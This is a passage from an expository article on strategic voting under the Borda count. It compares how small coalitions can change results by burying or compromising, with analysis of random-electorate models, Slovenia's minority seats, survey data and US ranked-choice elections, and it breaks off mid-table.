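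The full-points rule allows manipulation that complete ballots prevent. In an earlier election with 45 supporters of X, burying W could not elect X because the points taken from W put C in the lead. If 41 of these voters name only X, X wins with 95 points to W's 94 and C's 70.

The rule does make mutual burying less dangerous. If the 92 supporters of Orlando and New York in the three-city vote all name only their favourite, Orlando wins with 100 points to New York's 92 and Iqaluit's 16. But this also removes the main reason for either camp to vote honestly, which was the risk of electing Iqaluit.

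Under the reduced-points rule, a ballot naming only X puts X one point ahead of W, the same as an honest ballot, but reduces X's lead over C from two points to one. To bury W, the voter must rank other candidates and leave W off or put W last. A ballot that ranks r candidates, with X first and W left off, puts X r points ahead of W. In the 23-candidate election, a lone voter would need to rank X and all 21 of the others above W. Effective burying again requires giving other candidates points, so the risk of helping an unwanted candidate returns.

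If every voter names just one candidate, both rules produce the same winner as plurality. The difference matters when some voters rank several candidates and others don't.

### Slovenia's two minority seats

Slovenia's parliament has 88 ordinary seats and two for the Italian and Hungarian communities, which vote in separate constituencies. Slovenia used a points count for these two seats for many years. Jure Toplak, whom Fraenkel and Grofman consulted, explained that each community contained two or three interest groups, and that the Borda count would usually elect someone acceptable to all of them.

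Under the *National Assembly Elections Act* (State Electoral Commission, English text as of 2000), voters were to number the candidates in order of preference. Under Article 95, translated in *SLOVENIA- National Assembly Elections Act*, a first place earned as many points as there were candidates on the ballot paper, and each later place earned one point less than the place before it. The first choice therefore kept its full points even if the voter ranked nobody else. Descriptions of Slovenia as using the reduced-points rule do not match Article 95.

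Slovenia's scale ended at 1 instead of 0, so the effect of leaving W off the ballot depended on how unranked candidates were scored. According to Fraenkel and Grofman, they normally received zero, but received one point each in 2008. If they receive one point, leaving W off has the same effect on W as ranking W last. If they receive zero, W loses one more point. On a 3, 2, 1 scale with zero for unranked candidates, W leads the 60 to 40 election by 260 to 240. An X supporter who names only X takes two points from W, instead of the one point taken by ranking W last, so 11 voters are enough to elect X instead of 21.

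Official results for 2008, in the State Electoral Commission's *National communities*, allow a check on how this worked. Five candidates stood in each constituency.

| Community | Valid ballots | Winner's points | Runner-up's points | Average points per ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,337 | 3,896 | 3,336 | 11.3 |
| Hungarian | 3,699 | 11,003 | 9,748 | 11.3 |

Ballots averaged fewer than the 15 points a complete ballot was worth, so many voters must have ranked only some of the candidates. Fraenkel and Grofman report that about 42% ranked a second choice. If that share also held in 2008, and unranked candidates received one point each, a ballot with one name would have been worth nine points and the average ballot at most 11.5, which is close to the actual average. Under the reduced-points rule, the same share would have given an average of at most 6.9.

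Fairly small coalitions could have overturned both results. In the Italian constituency, a voter who had ranked the runner-up, Aurelio Juri, directly above the winner, Roberto Battelli, could have cut Battelli's lead by three points by naming only Juri. Juri would have won if 187 such voters, or 14% of those who cast valid ballots, had done this. In the Hungarian constituency, the equivalent figure was 419, or 11%. Both figures assume that enough voters ranked the two leaders in that order, which the published totals do not show. Many of Juri's supporters may already have named nobody else.

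The 58% of voters who gave no second choice were not necessarily voting tactically. Some may have known only one candidate or had no opinion about the rest, and others may have misunderstood the ballot. Whatever their reasons, the count was intended to find a broadly acceptable candidate, and most ballots listed no second choice. *Választás Nauruban* similarly argues that when voters need not rank everyone, it is often not in their interest to do so, which makes the count less successful at finding a compromise.

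Slovenia has since stopped using a points system for minority voters. The 2017 amendments, in Legislationline's *Act Amending the National Assembly Elections Act*, did not change the minority voting rules. But in the consolidated law that the State Electoral Commission published in 2021, each minority voter chooses one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. *SLOVENIA – National Assembly Election Act*, a translation of the law as of February 2024, contains the same winning rule. Some recent work, including *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025), still lists Slovenia among the countries that use the Borda count. Minority voters can no longer bury a candidate, although they may have reason to compromise.

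## Large random electorates: the smallest coalition that can change the result

Each figure so far describes a particular set of ballots. To compare voting rules more generally, researchers generate elections at random and ask how many voters it would take to change each result. Their most common model is Impartial Culture, in which each voter independently picks one of the m! possible rankings of m candidates, all equally likely. Three candidates have six possible rankings, so this is equivalent to rolling a fair die for each voter.

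Researchers who use this model know that real voters don't behave this way. Voters in the model rank the candidates at random, so no candidate is much more popular than another. This makes elections close and easy to manipulate, which is partly why Pritchard and Wilson chose the model.

### Why margins grow with the square root of the electorate

With three candidates, a random ballot gives each candidate 2, 1 or 0 points with equal probability. With 10,000 voters, each candidate should therefore get about 10,000 points. High and low scores mostly cancel out, so the typical deviation from this total grows only with the square root of the number of voters, n. It is about 0.82√n, or 82 points for 10,000 voters.

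Pritchard and Slinko's *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition* derives the average gap between first and second place. For the Borda count with three candidates, this gap is about 0.85√n.

| Voters | Average margin in points | Margin divided by number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.5 | 8.5% |
| 10,000 | 85 | 0.85% |
| 1,000,000 | 846 | 0.085% |

With three candidates, a voter can shift the margin by at most one point, so about 85 voters out of 10,000 can close the average gap. About 3,300 voters rank X directly above W, so there are far more potential recruits than needed.

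The third candidate, C, may still prevent X from winning. Suppose that W has 10,070 points, X has 9,985 and C has 9,945. If 86 voters change their ballots from X, W, C to X, C, W, W drops to 9,984, but C rises to 10,031 and wins. Burying alone cannot elect X here, because it leaves X's score at 9,985, below the average of 10,000. X can win if 70 voters bury W and 16 others compromise by changing their ballots from C, X, W to X, C, W. The totals are then 10,001 for X, 10,000 for W and 9,999 for C.

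In large random elections with three candidates, the runner-up's Borda score is below average half the time. When it is, burying alone cannot change the winner, however many voters do it. The 85 voters are therefore enough in a typical election only if some of them are willing to compromise when necessary.

### Pritchard and Wilson's reduction

Pritchard and Wilson first state the problem exactly, as an integer program, which is a minimisation problem with whole-number unknowns. The unknowns are how many voters to recruit with each ranking that puts X above W, and how many tactical ballots to cast with each ranking that puts X first. They look for the smallest coalition that brings X level with or ahead of every other candidate, without recruiting more voters with any ranking than the electorate has. With ten candidates, there are 1,814,400 possible kinds of recruit and 362,880 possible tactical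 ballots.

In a large electorate with n voters and m candidates, the supply of voters with a suitable ranking doesn't limit the coalition, because each ranking has about n/m! supporters and the number of recruits needed grows only with √n. Rounding to whole voters also makes little difference. In a small electorate, supply can be decisive. In an earlier example with eight voters, no coalition could elect X because nobody had the ranking C, X, W. One such voter could have brought X level with W.

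When there are enough voters with the required preferences, a search for the smallest coalition need only consider those that elect the runner-up, X. Suppose a coalition could elect the third-placed candidate. Swapping that candidate with X on all the coalition's honest and tactical ballots gives a coalition of the same size that can elect X, because X started with at least as many points.

The best recruits rank X directly above W. Suppose one voter ranks X several places above W, and another ranks W in the same position but X just above it. Both can cast the same tactical ballot, but the second voter raises X by more places by doing so.

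This leaves only m−1 kinds of recruit, according to the place, i, in which they rank X. Let zᵢ be the number of recruits of each kind. In Borda points, the coalition must meet two conditions:

(m−2) × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ₋₁) ≥ D

0 × z₁ + 1 × z₂ + … + (m−2) × zₘ₋₁ ≥ A − S(X)

S(X) is X's honest score, and A is the average score, n(m−1)/2. The first condition ensures that X draws level with W. The second ensures that X reaches at least A, so a coalition that chooses its ballots well can keep the other candidates from overtaking X.

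The final step replaces this minimisation with a maximisation that has the same answer but only two unknowns, λ and μ:

maximise λ(S(W) − A) + μ(A − S(X))

subject to (m−1−i)λ + (i−1)μ ≤ 1 for every i from 1 to m−1, and 0 ≤ λ ≤ μ.

Here λ is the value of taking one point from W, and μ is the value of giving one point to X, both measured in recruits. A voter who ranks X in place i and W just below can take m−1−i points from W and give i−1 to X. Under the constraint, no voter's contribution can be worth more than one recruit. Under the Borda count, the best values are always λ = μ = 1/(m−2), so the answer is D/(m−2), the same minimum as in the 60 to 40 election.

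Burying alone is enough only if X already meets the second condition, which happens in half of large random elections with three candidates. With six or more candidates, X nearly always meets it because the second-highest of many scores is rarely below average.

These results describe the limit as n grows. The proof allows for an error that doesn't depend on n but grows quickly with the number of candidates. By the formula in the 2007 version, the error could be as large as 24 voters with three candidates and about eight million with ten. The real error is probably far smaller, but for a town of 10,000, the results for many candidates are approximations with no guaranteed accuracy.

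### Borda against other points scales

With three candidates, the smallest Borda coalition divided by √n has the same distribution as the gap between the two highest of three independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Under plurality, it has the distribution of that gap divided by √3. For 10,000 voters, these limits give the following chances that a coalition of a given size could change the result:

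| Coalition of at most | Borda | Plurality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 voters | 8% | 14% |
| 50 voters | 38% | 60% |
| 100 voters | 66% | 89% |
| 200 voters | 93% | over 99% |

Borda does better than plurality because its scores are more spread out. With three candidates, a voter can shift the margin by one point under either rule, but the average margin is 85 points under Borda and 49 under plurality.

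This advantage shrinks with more candidates. The next table shows Pritchard and Slinko's figures multiplied by √n for n = 10,000 voters. Under half-approval, each voter gives one point to each of the top m/2 candidates, rounded down, and nothing to the rest.

| Candidates | Borda | Plurality | Half-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85 | 49 | 49 |
| 4 | 47 | 37 | 42 |
| 5 | 35 | 30 | 37 |
| 6 | 29 | 26 | 34 |
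| 10 | 20 | 17 | 28 |

The numbers in the Borda column fall as candidates are added, for much the same reason that hopeless candidates made burying easier. Going from three candidates to ten raises the average margin from 85 points to 163, but it also raises the most that one voter can shift the margin from one point to eight. The margin grows because the added candidates are as popular as the others, whereas adding hopeless candidates left it unchanged.

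Pritchard and Wilson compare the whole range of coalition sizes, not just the averages. In their terms, one rule dominates another if it is at least as hard to manipulate for coalitions of every size. Borda dominates plurality for any number of candidates. No other points scale dominates Borda with three or four candidates, but half-approval does with five or more. The differences are small with four, five and six candidates and clearer with ten and twenty, but the assumption that all candidates are about equally popular is least convincing there.

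Antiplurality gives one point to every candidate except the voter's last choice. Voters can only choose whom to put last, so they cannot elect a runner-up with a below-average score. About half of large three-candidate elections are therefore immune to coalitions of any size. For every other points scale, the chance that some coalition can succeed approaches 100% as the electorate grows. Counting manipulable elections would therefore show almost no difference between plurality and Borda, although Borda requires a coalition 1.7 times as large on average.

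### The case for Borda

Supporters of the Borda count can cite two results about small groups. In the older one, from *Susceptibility to manipulation*, Saari considers a small group of voters who try to reverse the order of two candidates while everyone else votes honestly. He assumes that all distributions of voters over the rankings are equally likely, as are all target pairs and all kinds of tactical voter, and measures the share of distributions in which the attempt works.

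With three candidates, the Borda count is the points scale least vulnerable to such groups, though the differences between scales are small. With four, the least vulnerable scale gives equal points to each voter's top two candidates and none to the others. With five, it gives 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 points, from first place to last. Borda is nearly as resistant in both cases. Plurality and antiplurality are tied as the most vulnerable scales for any number of candidates.

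Saari explains his result in terms of power and opportunity. Borda gives a tactical voter more power over the margin, but its evenly spaced points leave fewer elections close enough for a small group to change. Power matters more for large, coordinated groups, and Saari expected Borda to do worse than plurality against them. His result therefore does not show that Borda can resist a party that can instruct thousands of supporters.

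It also depends on treating all kinds of tactical voter as equally likely. Saari proves that, for three candidates, any points scale can be the best if some kinds are more common than others. His example is a close contest between two candidates in which nobody ranks the third first, where plurality encourages honest voting and antiplurality is the worst choice. The 60 to 40 election fits that description, since nobody puts C first and X's supporters can only bury W.

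The other result, from Pritchard and Slinko, concerns what they call the threshold coalition size, which is the winning margin divided by the largest shift any one voter could make. Under Borda, this size is D/(m−2). They prove that, in large electorates, the points scale with the highest average size over random elections is Borda for three or four candidates and half-approval for five or more.

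The threshold measures how many voters it takes to bring X level with W, whether or not X then wins. The smallest manipulating coalition must also keep the other candidates behind X and be drawn from voters in the electorate. In the earlier example with 10,000 voters, 86 burying voters exceeded the threshold of 85, but C won.

Under Borda, the averages of the two measures in large random electorates differ by an amount that is negligible next to √n. They differ more for scales close to antiplurality, where electing a below-average runner-up can take a huge coalition. The average size of the smallest coalition grows without limit as the scale approaches antiplurality, so no scale is best. Pritchard and Slinko consider this absurd and use the threshold instead. Their choice is reasonable for measuring how easily voters can defeat W, but it ignores the risk of electing C, which is a real deterrent.

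Neither measure shows how hard the recruits are to find. In *A New Measure of Manipulability of Voting Rules*, Reyhani, Pritchard and Wilson propose counting how many randomly chosen voters an organiser would have to approach before a coalition could succeed. In large random electorates, a randomly chosen voter can shift the Borda margin by (m−2)/3 points on average, with those who prefer W counted as zero. The organiser would have to approach about three times as many voters as the smallest coalition contains, or about 255 out of 10,000 with three candidates.

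### Why the worked elections look so different

In the 60 to 40 election, W was safe under plurality but not under Borda. With 100,000 voters split the same way, W's Borda margin is 20,000 points, whereas the average margin under Impartial Culture is 268. Under Impartial Culture, each candidate gets about a third of the first places, so a majority favourite almost never appears. The model therefore leaves out nearly all the elections in which the winner is safe under plurality but not under Borda.

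A second model, Impartial Anonymous Culture, includes many of them. It treats every possible division of the voters among the rankings as equally likely, so a division of 60 to 40 between two rankings is as probable as an even spread over all six. With three candidates and a large electorate, some candidate has a majority of first places in 9/16 of elections. Pritchard and Wilson, in *Exact results on manipulability of positional voting rules*, calculated how often coalitions could succeed among 150 voters under both models:

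| Coalition of at most | Borda, Impartial Culture | Plurality, Impartial Culture | Borda, Anonymous Culture | Plurality, Anonymous Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 voter | 10.1% | 16.8% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 10 voters | 59.1% | 81.9% | 13.7% | 15.7% |
| 20 voters | 87.4% | 97.5% | 25.4% | 23.2% |
| 50 voters | 99.6% | 98.2% | 47.5% | 28.9% |
| Any size | 99.6% | 98.2% | 49.7% | 29.2% |

In both models, Borda is harder than plurality for one voter or a coalition of ten to manipulate. Large coalitions can manipulate Borda slightly more easily than plurality under Impartial Culture and much more easily under the anonymous model, as Saari expected. The 60 to 40 election requires a coalition of 31 of the 150 voters, which is large by this standard.

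The arguments for Borda also compare it only with other points scales, not with instant-runoff voting or methods that always elect a Condorcet winner. Slinko reports in *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances* that earlier researchers studied large three-candidate elections under the anonymous model. They found that some coalition could succeed in about half of elections under Borda, 7/24 under plurality, and only 3/16 under Copeland's method, which elects the candidate with the best record in one-on-one contests.

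A voting rule can be open to manipulation less often than others but take fewer voters to manipulate when it is. Pritchard and Slinko discuss an earlier simulation by Chamberlin, with three candidates and 1,000 voters, in which instant-runoff voting was manipulable in only about 30% of elections. But in the elections where all the rules tested were manipulable, the smallest coalition averaged 5.9 voters under instant-runoff voting, 12.4 under plurality and 15.4 under Borda.

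### How the chance grows with the size of the coalition

Slinko bounded the chance that k voters in an electorate of n can change the result. The chance is at most a constant times k/n under the anonymous model and a constant times k/√n under Impartial Culture, so a small group's influence disappears as the electorate grows. These limits apply to every points scale that gives each place more points than the next, including Borda, and cover any change of winner, even one that the k voters wouldn't want.

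The chance of success depends heavily on which model of the electorate is used. For Borda with three candidates and n voters, Slinko cites an exact chance of 25/(12n) for a single voter under the anonymous model, which is about one in 4,800 with 10,000 voters. Under Impartial Culture, the chance with the same number of voters is nearly one in 100. To keep a fixed chance of success as the electorate grows, a group needs to grow only in proportion to √n under Impartial Culture, but must remain a fixed share of the voters under the anonymous model.

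Slinko's limits show only how high the chance could be. Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, establishes how high it actually is, up to a constant factor. For the Borda count and many other rules, the chance that a coalition of at most B voters can manipulate the election is of the order of

min(B/√n, 1).

Each additional voter, up to about √n, therefore raises the coalition's chance of being able to change the result by roughly the same amount. Under Borda with three candidates, that chance is about 8% for both ten voters out of 10,000 and 100 out of a million. Before this result, the best general lower bound for a single voter under rules such as Borda was of the order of 1/n⁶⁷, which is practically zero.

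Many rules share this rate, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them. They differ in the constant factor, where Borda beats plurality in the earlier tables. Xia also considers coalitions that want to elect the candidate in last place. Under Borda, their chance of success is on the order of (B/√n)ᵐ⁻¹ for coalitions smaller than √n, so with three candidates, halving the coalition cuts the chance to about a quarter.

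Xia's result holds even when some rankings are more likely than others. It covers a broad class of models in which voters choose independently, each with some chance of choosing any ranking, and an imaginary adversary picks the least favourable probabilities from a given set. If a second adversary can then alter a fixed share of the ballots, however small, even a single manipulator's chance of changing the result no longer shrinks as the electorate grows. The square-root rate therefore holds only if no organised bloc is large enough to bring the election close to a tie.

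When the probabilities clearly favour one candidate, however, the general theorem implies that a coalition's chance of changing the result is exponentially small until the coalition reaches a certain share of the electorate. In a large random electorate that closely resembled the 60 to 40 election, that share under Borda would be about 20%, or just under 1% with twenty hopeless candidates added, which matches the earlier counts.

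## Recorded ballots: Borda compared with other rules on film ratings and real elections

Most real elections have a clear front-runner, unlike those generated by Impartial Culture, so Durand compares voting rules in a model called Perturbed Culture. Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced it in 1967 to study how often elections lack a Condorcet winner. With probability θ, a voter holds a fixed ranking that is the same for everyone; otherwise, the voter picks a ranking at random. In a large electorate, a share θ of the voters therefore agree completely. W is the first candidate in the fixed ranking, and X is the second.

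### How much agreement protects W

Suppose that there are 1,000 voters and ten candidates, and that θ is 70%. On average, 700 voters rank W first and X second, and the other 300 vote at random. Half of those 300 prefer X to W. If all 150 put X first and W last, the totals change as follows:

| | Honest ballots | After 150 voters bury W |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who rank W above X | 850 | 850 |
| Voters who rank W above each other candidate | 850 | 800 |
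| Voters who rank X above each other candidate | 850 | 900 |
| W's Borda score | 7,650 | 7,250 |
| X's Borda score | 6,950 | 7,350 |

X wins by 100 points, although 85% of the voters prefer W to X and about 73% rank W first.

The same calculation works for any θ and any number of candidates, m. The coalition consists of the random voters who prefer X to W, who make up (1−θ)/2 of the electorate. Take any third candidate, d. Three of the six possible orders of W, X and d put W above X. Two of those three also put W above d, and one puts X above d. Per voter in the electorate, the scores after the burying are therefore

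W: θ + (1−θ)/2 + (m−2) × [θ + (1−θ)/3]

X: (1−θ)/2 + (m−2) × [θ + 2(1−θ)/3].

X's lead is (m−2)(1−θ)/3 − θ, which is positive when

θ < (m−2)/(m+1).

Durand proves that this is a sharp threshold. As the electorate grows, the chance that some coalition can change the Borda winner approaches 100% if θ is below the threshold and zero if it is above, exponentially fast in both cases. The coalition's ballots must also keep the other candidates behind X. When θ is more than a third, the reversed order described earlier is enough. When θ is lower, Durand splits the coalition between the fixed order and its reverse, so that the other candidates finish level with one another.

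At the threshold, 1−θ is 3/(m+1), so the voters who prefer X to W make up 3/(2(m+1)) of the electorate. All of them must rank X first and W last, which a few already do.

| Candidates | Threshold for θ | Voters who prefer X to W at the threshold | Voters who must change their ballots at the threshold | Coalition needed when θ is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 37.5% | 25% | 20% |
| 4 | 40% | 30% | 25% | 10% |
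| 5 | 50% | 25% | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 72.7% | 13.6% | 13.3% | 2.5% |

With ten candidates, the 13.6% is not far above 1/m, the lowest share that can defeat W. The last column describes an easier task. The random ballots favour neither leader on average, and each voter with the fixed ranking gives W one point more than X, so the margin D is θn points. By the earlier formula, X needs just over θn/(m−2) voters to defeat W. If a fifth of the voters share a ranking, increasing the number of candidates from three to ten reduces the coalition needed from 20% of the electorate to 2.5%, even though the added candidates are not hopeless.

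### Thresholds for other rules

Durand derives a threshold for each standard rule that uses rankings. Maximin elects the candidate whose worst one-on-one result is the least bad. Baldwin's rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score and recalculates the points. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. The last column gives (1−θ)/2 at the threshold, which is the smallest share of voters preferring X that could defeat W in this model.

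| Rule | Threshold for θ | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | Share preferring X at the threshold, 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Maximin | 1/7 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 42.9% |
| Baldwin | (m−2)/(4m−5) | 14.3% | 20% | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Black | 1/4 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Plurality | (m−2)/(3m−2) | 14.3% | 23.1% | 28.6% | 35.7% |
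| Borda | (m−2)/(m+1) | 25% | 50% | 72.7% | 13.6% |

Antiplurality does worse than Borda, because it can be manipulated at any θ short of complete agreement. An elimination rule based on last places also has a higher threshold than Borda. But with ten candidates, every rule in the table except Borda requires more than a third of the voters to prefer X.

Instant-runoff voting does best because W only has to avoid finishing last in each round. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, defines a "Super Condorcet Winner" as a candidate who has more than an equal share of first choices in every group of candidates that includes them, which is more than half against any one rival, more than a third against any two, and so on. If W is one, the voters who rank W first among the remaining candidates have no reason to help X. As long as they vote honestly,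 W has more than the average number of votes in every round and cannot be eliminated. In the model, even a tiny θ is enough to give a large electorate such a candidate.

With many candidates, Baldwin's rule is much harder to manipulate than Borda, although it also uses Borda points. To eliminate W under Baldwin's rule, the coalition must lower W's score to the average. Under Borda, it only has to lower W's score below that of X, who is usually well above the average because the voters with the fixed ranking all put X second. In the 1,000-voter election, the average score is 4,500 and the burying voters lower W only to 7,250, so W loses to X under Borda but is far from being eliminated under Baldwin's rule.

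### Why Black's rule stays at one quarter

Under Black's rule, X's supporters first have to stop W from being the Condorcet winner on the ballots as cast. To do this, they must get a third candidate, C, to at least tie W head to head, because they already rank X above W and cannot improve X's result against W.

X's supporters cannot change the ballots of voters who prefer W to both X and C. In the model, these voters make up θ + (1−θ)/3 of the electorate, which is more than half when θ exceeds 1/4. W then beats C whatever X's supporters do. The same is true for every other third candidate, so the threshold doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

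Borda adds up the votes lost in all these contests. In the 1,000-voter election, burying makes W lose 50 votes against each of eight candidates, or 400 points, and X gains 400 points against the same eight. W still beats each of them by 800 to 200, so Black's rule elects W.

The difference is just as large in the 60 to 40 election, where one voter can defeat W under Borda once 20 hopeless candidates are added. Under Black's rule, W wins even if all 40 of X's supporters bury W, because W still beats every other candidate by at least 60 to 40.

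With three candidates, the two rules have the same threshold because there is only one third candidate. Black's rule therefore gives a Condorcet winner the most protection from burying when there are many candidates.

### Defeating a Condorcet winner by creating a cycle

Black's rule does not protect every Condorcet winner. In the first section's 100-voter election, only 48 voters prefer W to both X and C. If 47 of X's 49 supporters bury W, then W and C tie 50–50. W still beats X, and X beats C, so no candidate beats both rivals. Black's rule then uses the Borda scores, and X wins with 122 points to W's 101 and C's 77. If the other two X supporters also bury W, C beats W and the three candidates form a cycle.

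Under Borda, 27 burying voters are enough in the same election. Black's rule raises the number by 20, but X still has enough supporters.

Durand, Mathieu and Noirie show in *Can a Condorcet Rule Have a Low Coalitional Manipulability?* that no rule which always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists is immune to burying. In one of their examples, three voters rank the candidates A, C, B; B, C, A; and C, A, B. C is the Condorcet winner. If the first voter buries C by voting A, B, C, each candidate beats one rival and loses to the other. If the rule then elects A, the first voter has gained by burying C. If it elects B or C instead, that candidate's first-choice supporter can gain in the same way from a matching set of honest ballots.

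A candidate is a resistant Condorcet winner if, for any two rivals, a majority prefers that candidate to both. Such a candidate is safe from burying under every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. W is resistant in the 60 to 40 election because 60 voters prefer W to everyone else. Orlando is not resistant in the three-city vote, because only 48 of the 100 voters put it above both New York and Iqaluit.

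Adding Black's provision cannot make matters worse, a possibility Durand and colleagues also consider. Whenever a coalition can manipulate Black's rule, some coalition could manipulate Borda with the same electorate. Ignoring ties, there are two cases. In the first, W is both the Condorcet winner and the honest Borda winner. A coalition that elects X under Black's rule cannot have made X the Condorcet winner, because W still beats X. X must have won on Borda points, so the same ballots would elect X under Borda. In the second, a majority prefers some other candidate to the honest Borda winner, and could elect that candidate under Borda if it knew how everyone else was voting.

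Supporters of Borda can reasonably object that Black's rule ignores the points whenever there is a Condorcet winner, and so gives up what they value in the count. The theorem concerns only resistance to tactical voting, but it holds for every possible electorate and does not depend on the Perturbed Culture model.

### Film ratings and recorded elections

Durand tested the model's predictions on two collections of recorded preferences, since real voters do not divide neatly into one bloc with identical views and others who choose at random.

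| | Netflix film ratings | FairVote political elections |
|---|---|---|
| Original sets of preferences | 2,243 | 162 |
| Versions tested | 11,215 | 10,044 |
| Candidates | 3 to 11 | 3 to 11 |
| Voters | 1,000 to 91,880 | 1,560 to 299,107 |
| What random noise was used for | Breaking ties between equal ratings | Completing short ballots |

For each version, a computer program searched for a coalition of any size that could change the winner. On the Netflix data, Borda and Black's rule were about equally vulnerable with three candidates. Borda became more vulnerable than Black's rule as the number of candidates grew, as the thresholds imply. Instant-runoff voting was manipulable in fewer than 12% of cases for every number of candidates.

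The political elections were manipulable much less often than the film ratings, but the order of the rules was very similar. With five candidates, the order by threshold closely matched the observed order in both collections. The main exceptions were two less common methods, Bucklin's rule and Coombs' rule. The model has no settings that Durand could have fitted to the data, so this agreement is good evidence that Borda's problem with long ballots is not limited to invented electorates.

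The FairVote evidence is narrower than the total of 10,044 elections suggests, because these are noisy versions of only 162 original elections, an average of 62 versions each. The noise also creates preferences that voters never expressed. Someone who ranked only C, and has no opinion about X or W, may appear in one version as preferring X to W and therefore as a voter who might bury W to help X. Someone who ranked only X may appear as ranking W second, which leaves room to bury W, or last, which leaves none. The noise could therefore make Borda look either more or less vulnerable to burying.

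Most of the political ballots come from instant-runoff elections, where burying a rival achieves nothing, so voters had little reason to disguise their opinion of the front-runner.

The tests also assume that W's supporters do not respond. In the 1,000-voter election, X's final lead is 100 points. Each of the 700 voters who rank W first and X second can take eight points from X by moving X to last place, so 13 of them can restore W's win. Durand's classification still counts this election as manipulable, and it does not rate a rule higher for letting a small number of voters reverse the manipulation.

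### Separating burying from compromising

Durand's rates cover every kind of dishonest ranking, while Green-Armytage estimated burying and compromising separately. Green-Armytage used simulated electorates and 21,474 responses from 1968 to 2008 to the American National Election Studies, surveys that ask people to rate politicians from 0 to 100. For each presidential election year, Green-Armytage formed every possible group of three to six of the politicians rated that year and treated each group as an election. This gave 931 elections with three candidates and 1,764 with six. To avoid random tie-breaking, Green-Armytage excluded respondents from any election in which they had rated two of the candidates equally.

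| Candidates | Borda: burying alone | Borda: compromising alone | Borda: any tactic | Plurality: any tactic | Maximin: any tactic | Instant-runoff: any tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29.7% | 20.2% | 55.3% | 28.9% | 28.0% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 43.1% | 40.3% | 77.8% | 50.5% | 41.3% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 55.7% | 88.5% | 62.3% | 50.6% | 13.2% |
| 6 | 53.8% | 64.8% | 92.1% | 69.6% | 56.8% | 22.1% |

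In the recorded ballots, opportunities for burying are more common with three or four candidates, and opportunities for compromising are more common with five or six. In simulations, which tactic works more often depends on the model of the electorate. In the four-dimensional political space described earlier, burying alone worked in 59% of six-candidate elections and compromising alone in 36%. In Impartial Culture with 29 voters, the figures were 33% and 88%. The evidence that Borda is vulnerable overall is therefore firmer than the evidence about which tactic works more often.

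Averaged over the three kinds of electorate, in 97% of the elections where a coalition could manipulate Borda, it could succeed simply by having everyone who preferred X to W put X first and W last.

Burying alone can work more often than the estimates suggest. Green-Armytage checked whether X would win if every voter who preferred X to W moved W to last place and changed nothing else. This misses elections in which some of them should bury W but not all. Here is an example with 100 voters:

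| Voters | Honest ranking |
|---|---|
| 45 | X, W, C |
| 20 | W, X, C |
| 4 | W, C, X |
| 31 | C, W, X |

W has 124 points, X has 110 and C has 66. If 15 of the 45 voters bury W, X wins with 110 points to W's 109 and C's 81. But if all 45 do, C wins with 111 points to X's 110, which counts as a failure in the test.

This also complicates the comparison with other rules. Green-Armytage classes Borda as only moderately vulnerable to burying. Range voting, in which voters give each candidate any score within fixed limits, was open to burying in 45% of the three-candidate survey elections and 87% of those with six. But a range voter can lower W's score without raising anyone else's, so the test cannot miss opportunities in the same way. Instant-runoff voting, like plurality, is immune to burying, because a ballot that ranks X above W cannot count for W or any other candidate below X until X is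 eliminated.

### Borda on American ranked ballots

Neither set of estimates gives the coalition size in a particular real election. For some elections, it can be calculated from *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, in which Bradley Fox and Benjamin Bruyns recounted 421 American ranked-choice elections held between 2004 and 2023.

They tried the full-points and reduced-points rules for short ballots, along with three other versions. In the averaged version, ranked candidates keep their full points, and unranked candidates equally share the points a complete ballot would have given them. The other two versions also use averaging but give extra weight to high places. With six candidates, one uses a scale of 16, 11, 7, 4, 2 and 1, and the other uses 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

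| Version | Condorcet winner loses | Leaving candidates off can elect a preferred candidate | Compromising can elect a preferred candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 3.1% | 22.3% | 13.8% |
| Full-points | 4.8% | 46.6% | 10.0% |
| Reduced-points | 5.5% | Impossible | 20.4% |
| 16, 11, 7, 4, 2, 1 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 16.6% |
| 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | 2.6% | 12.1% | 17.6% |

The middle column covers only burying by shortening the ballot. Voters can also bury W by ranking W last on a complete ballot, even under the reduced-points rule. In the averaged version with three candidates, a voter whose true ranking is X, W, C takes half a point from W by naming only X, but a whole point by voting X, C, W.

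Even with only two candidates, when burying on a complete ballot is impossible, the full-points rule can elect the candidate with fewer first places. In a 2018 election in San Leandro, California, Aguilar beat Thomas by 11,902 first places to 11,358. More of Thomas's supporters than Aguilar's left the opposing candidate off their ballots, so Thomas would have won under the full-points rule by 30,286 points to 30,226.

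Very small groups of voters could have changed some of the results, though not always against the Condorcet winner. In the 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president, Richards was the Condorcet winner, but Crowley would have won under the full-points rule by 432 points. If 217 voters who ranked Richards first and Crowley second had left Crowley off their ballots, Richards would have won. Those 217 were about one in 900 of the 195,096 voters.

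In Alaska's House District 6 in 2022, Vance had 52% of first places, but Flora would have won the averaged count by 92.5 points. Of the 735 Vance supporters who ranked Flora second, only 93 would have needed to rank Flora last for Vance to win. In both elections, burying would have corrected the honest Borda result by the majority's standard.

Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives, also in 2022, shows how burying can go wrong on real ballots. The candidates were Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Begich and Palin. Begich was the Condorcet winner, but instant-runoff voting elected Peltola. All five versions of Borda would have elected Begich. The table starts from the published totals for the averaged version and shows two ways voters could have responded.

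| Ballots | Begich | Peltola | Palin | Winner |
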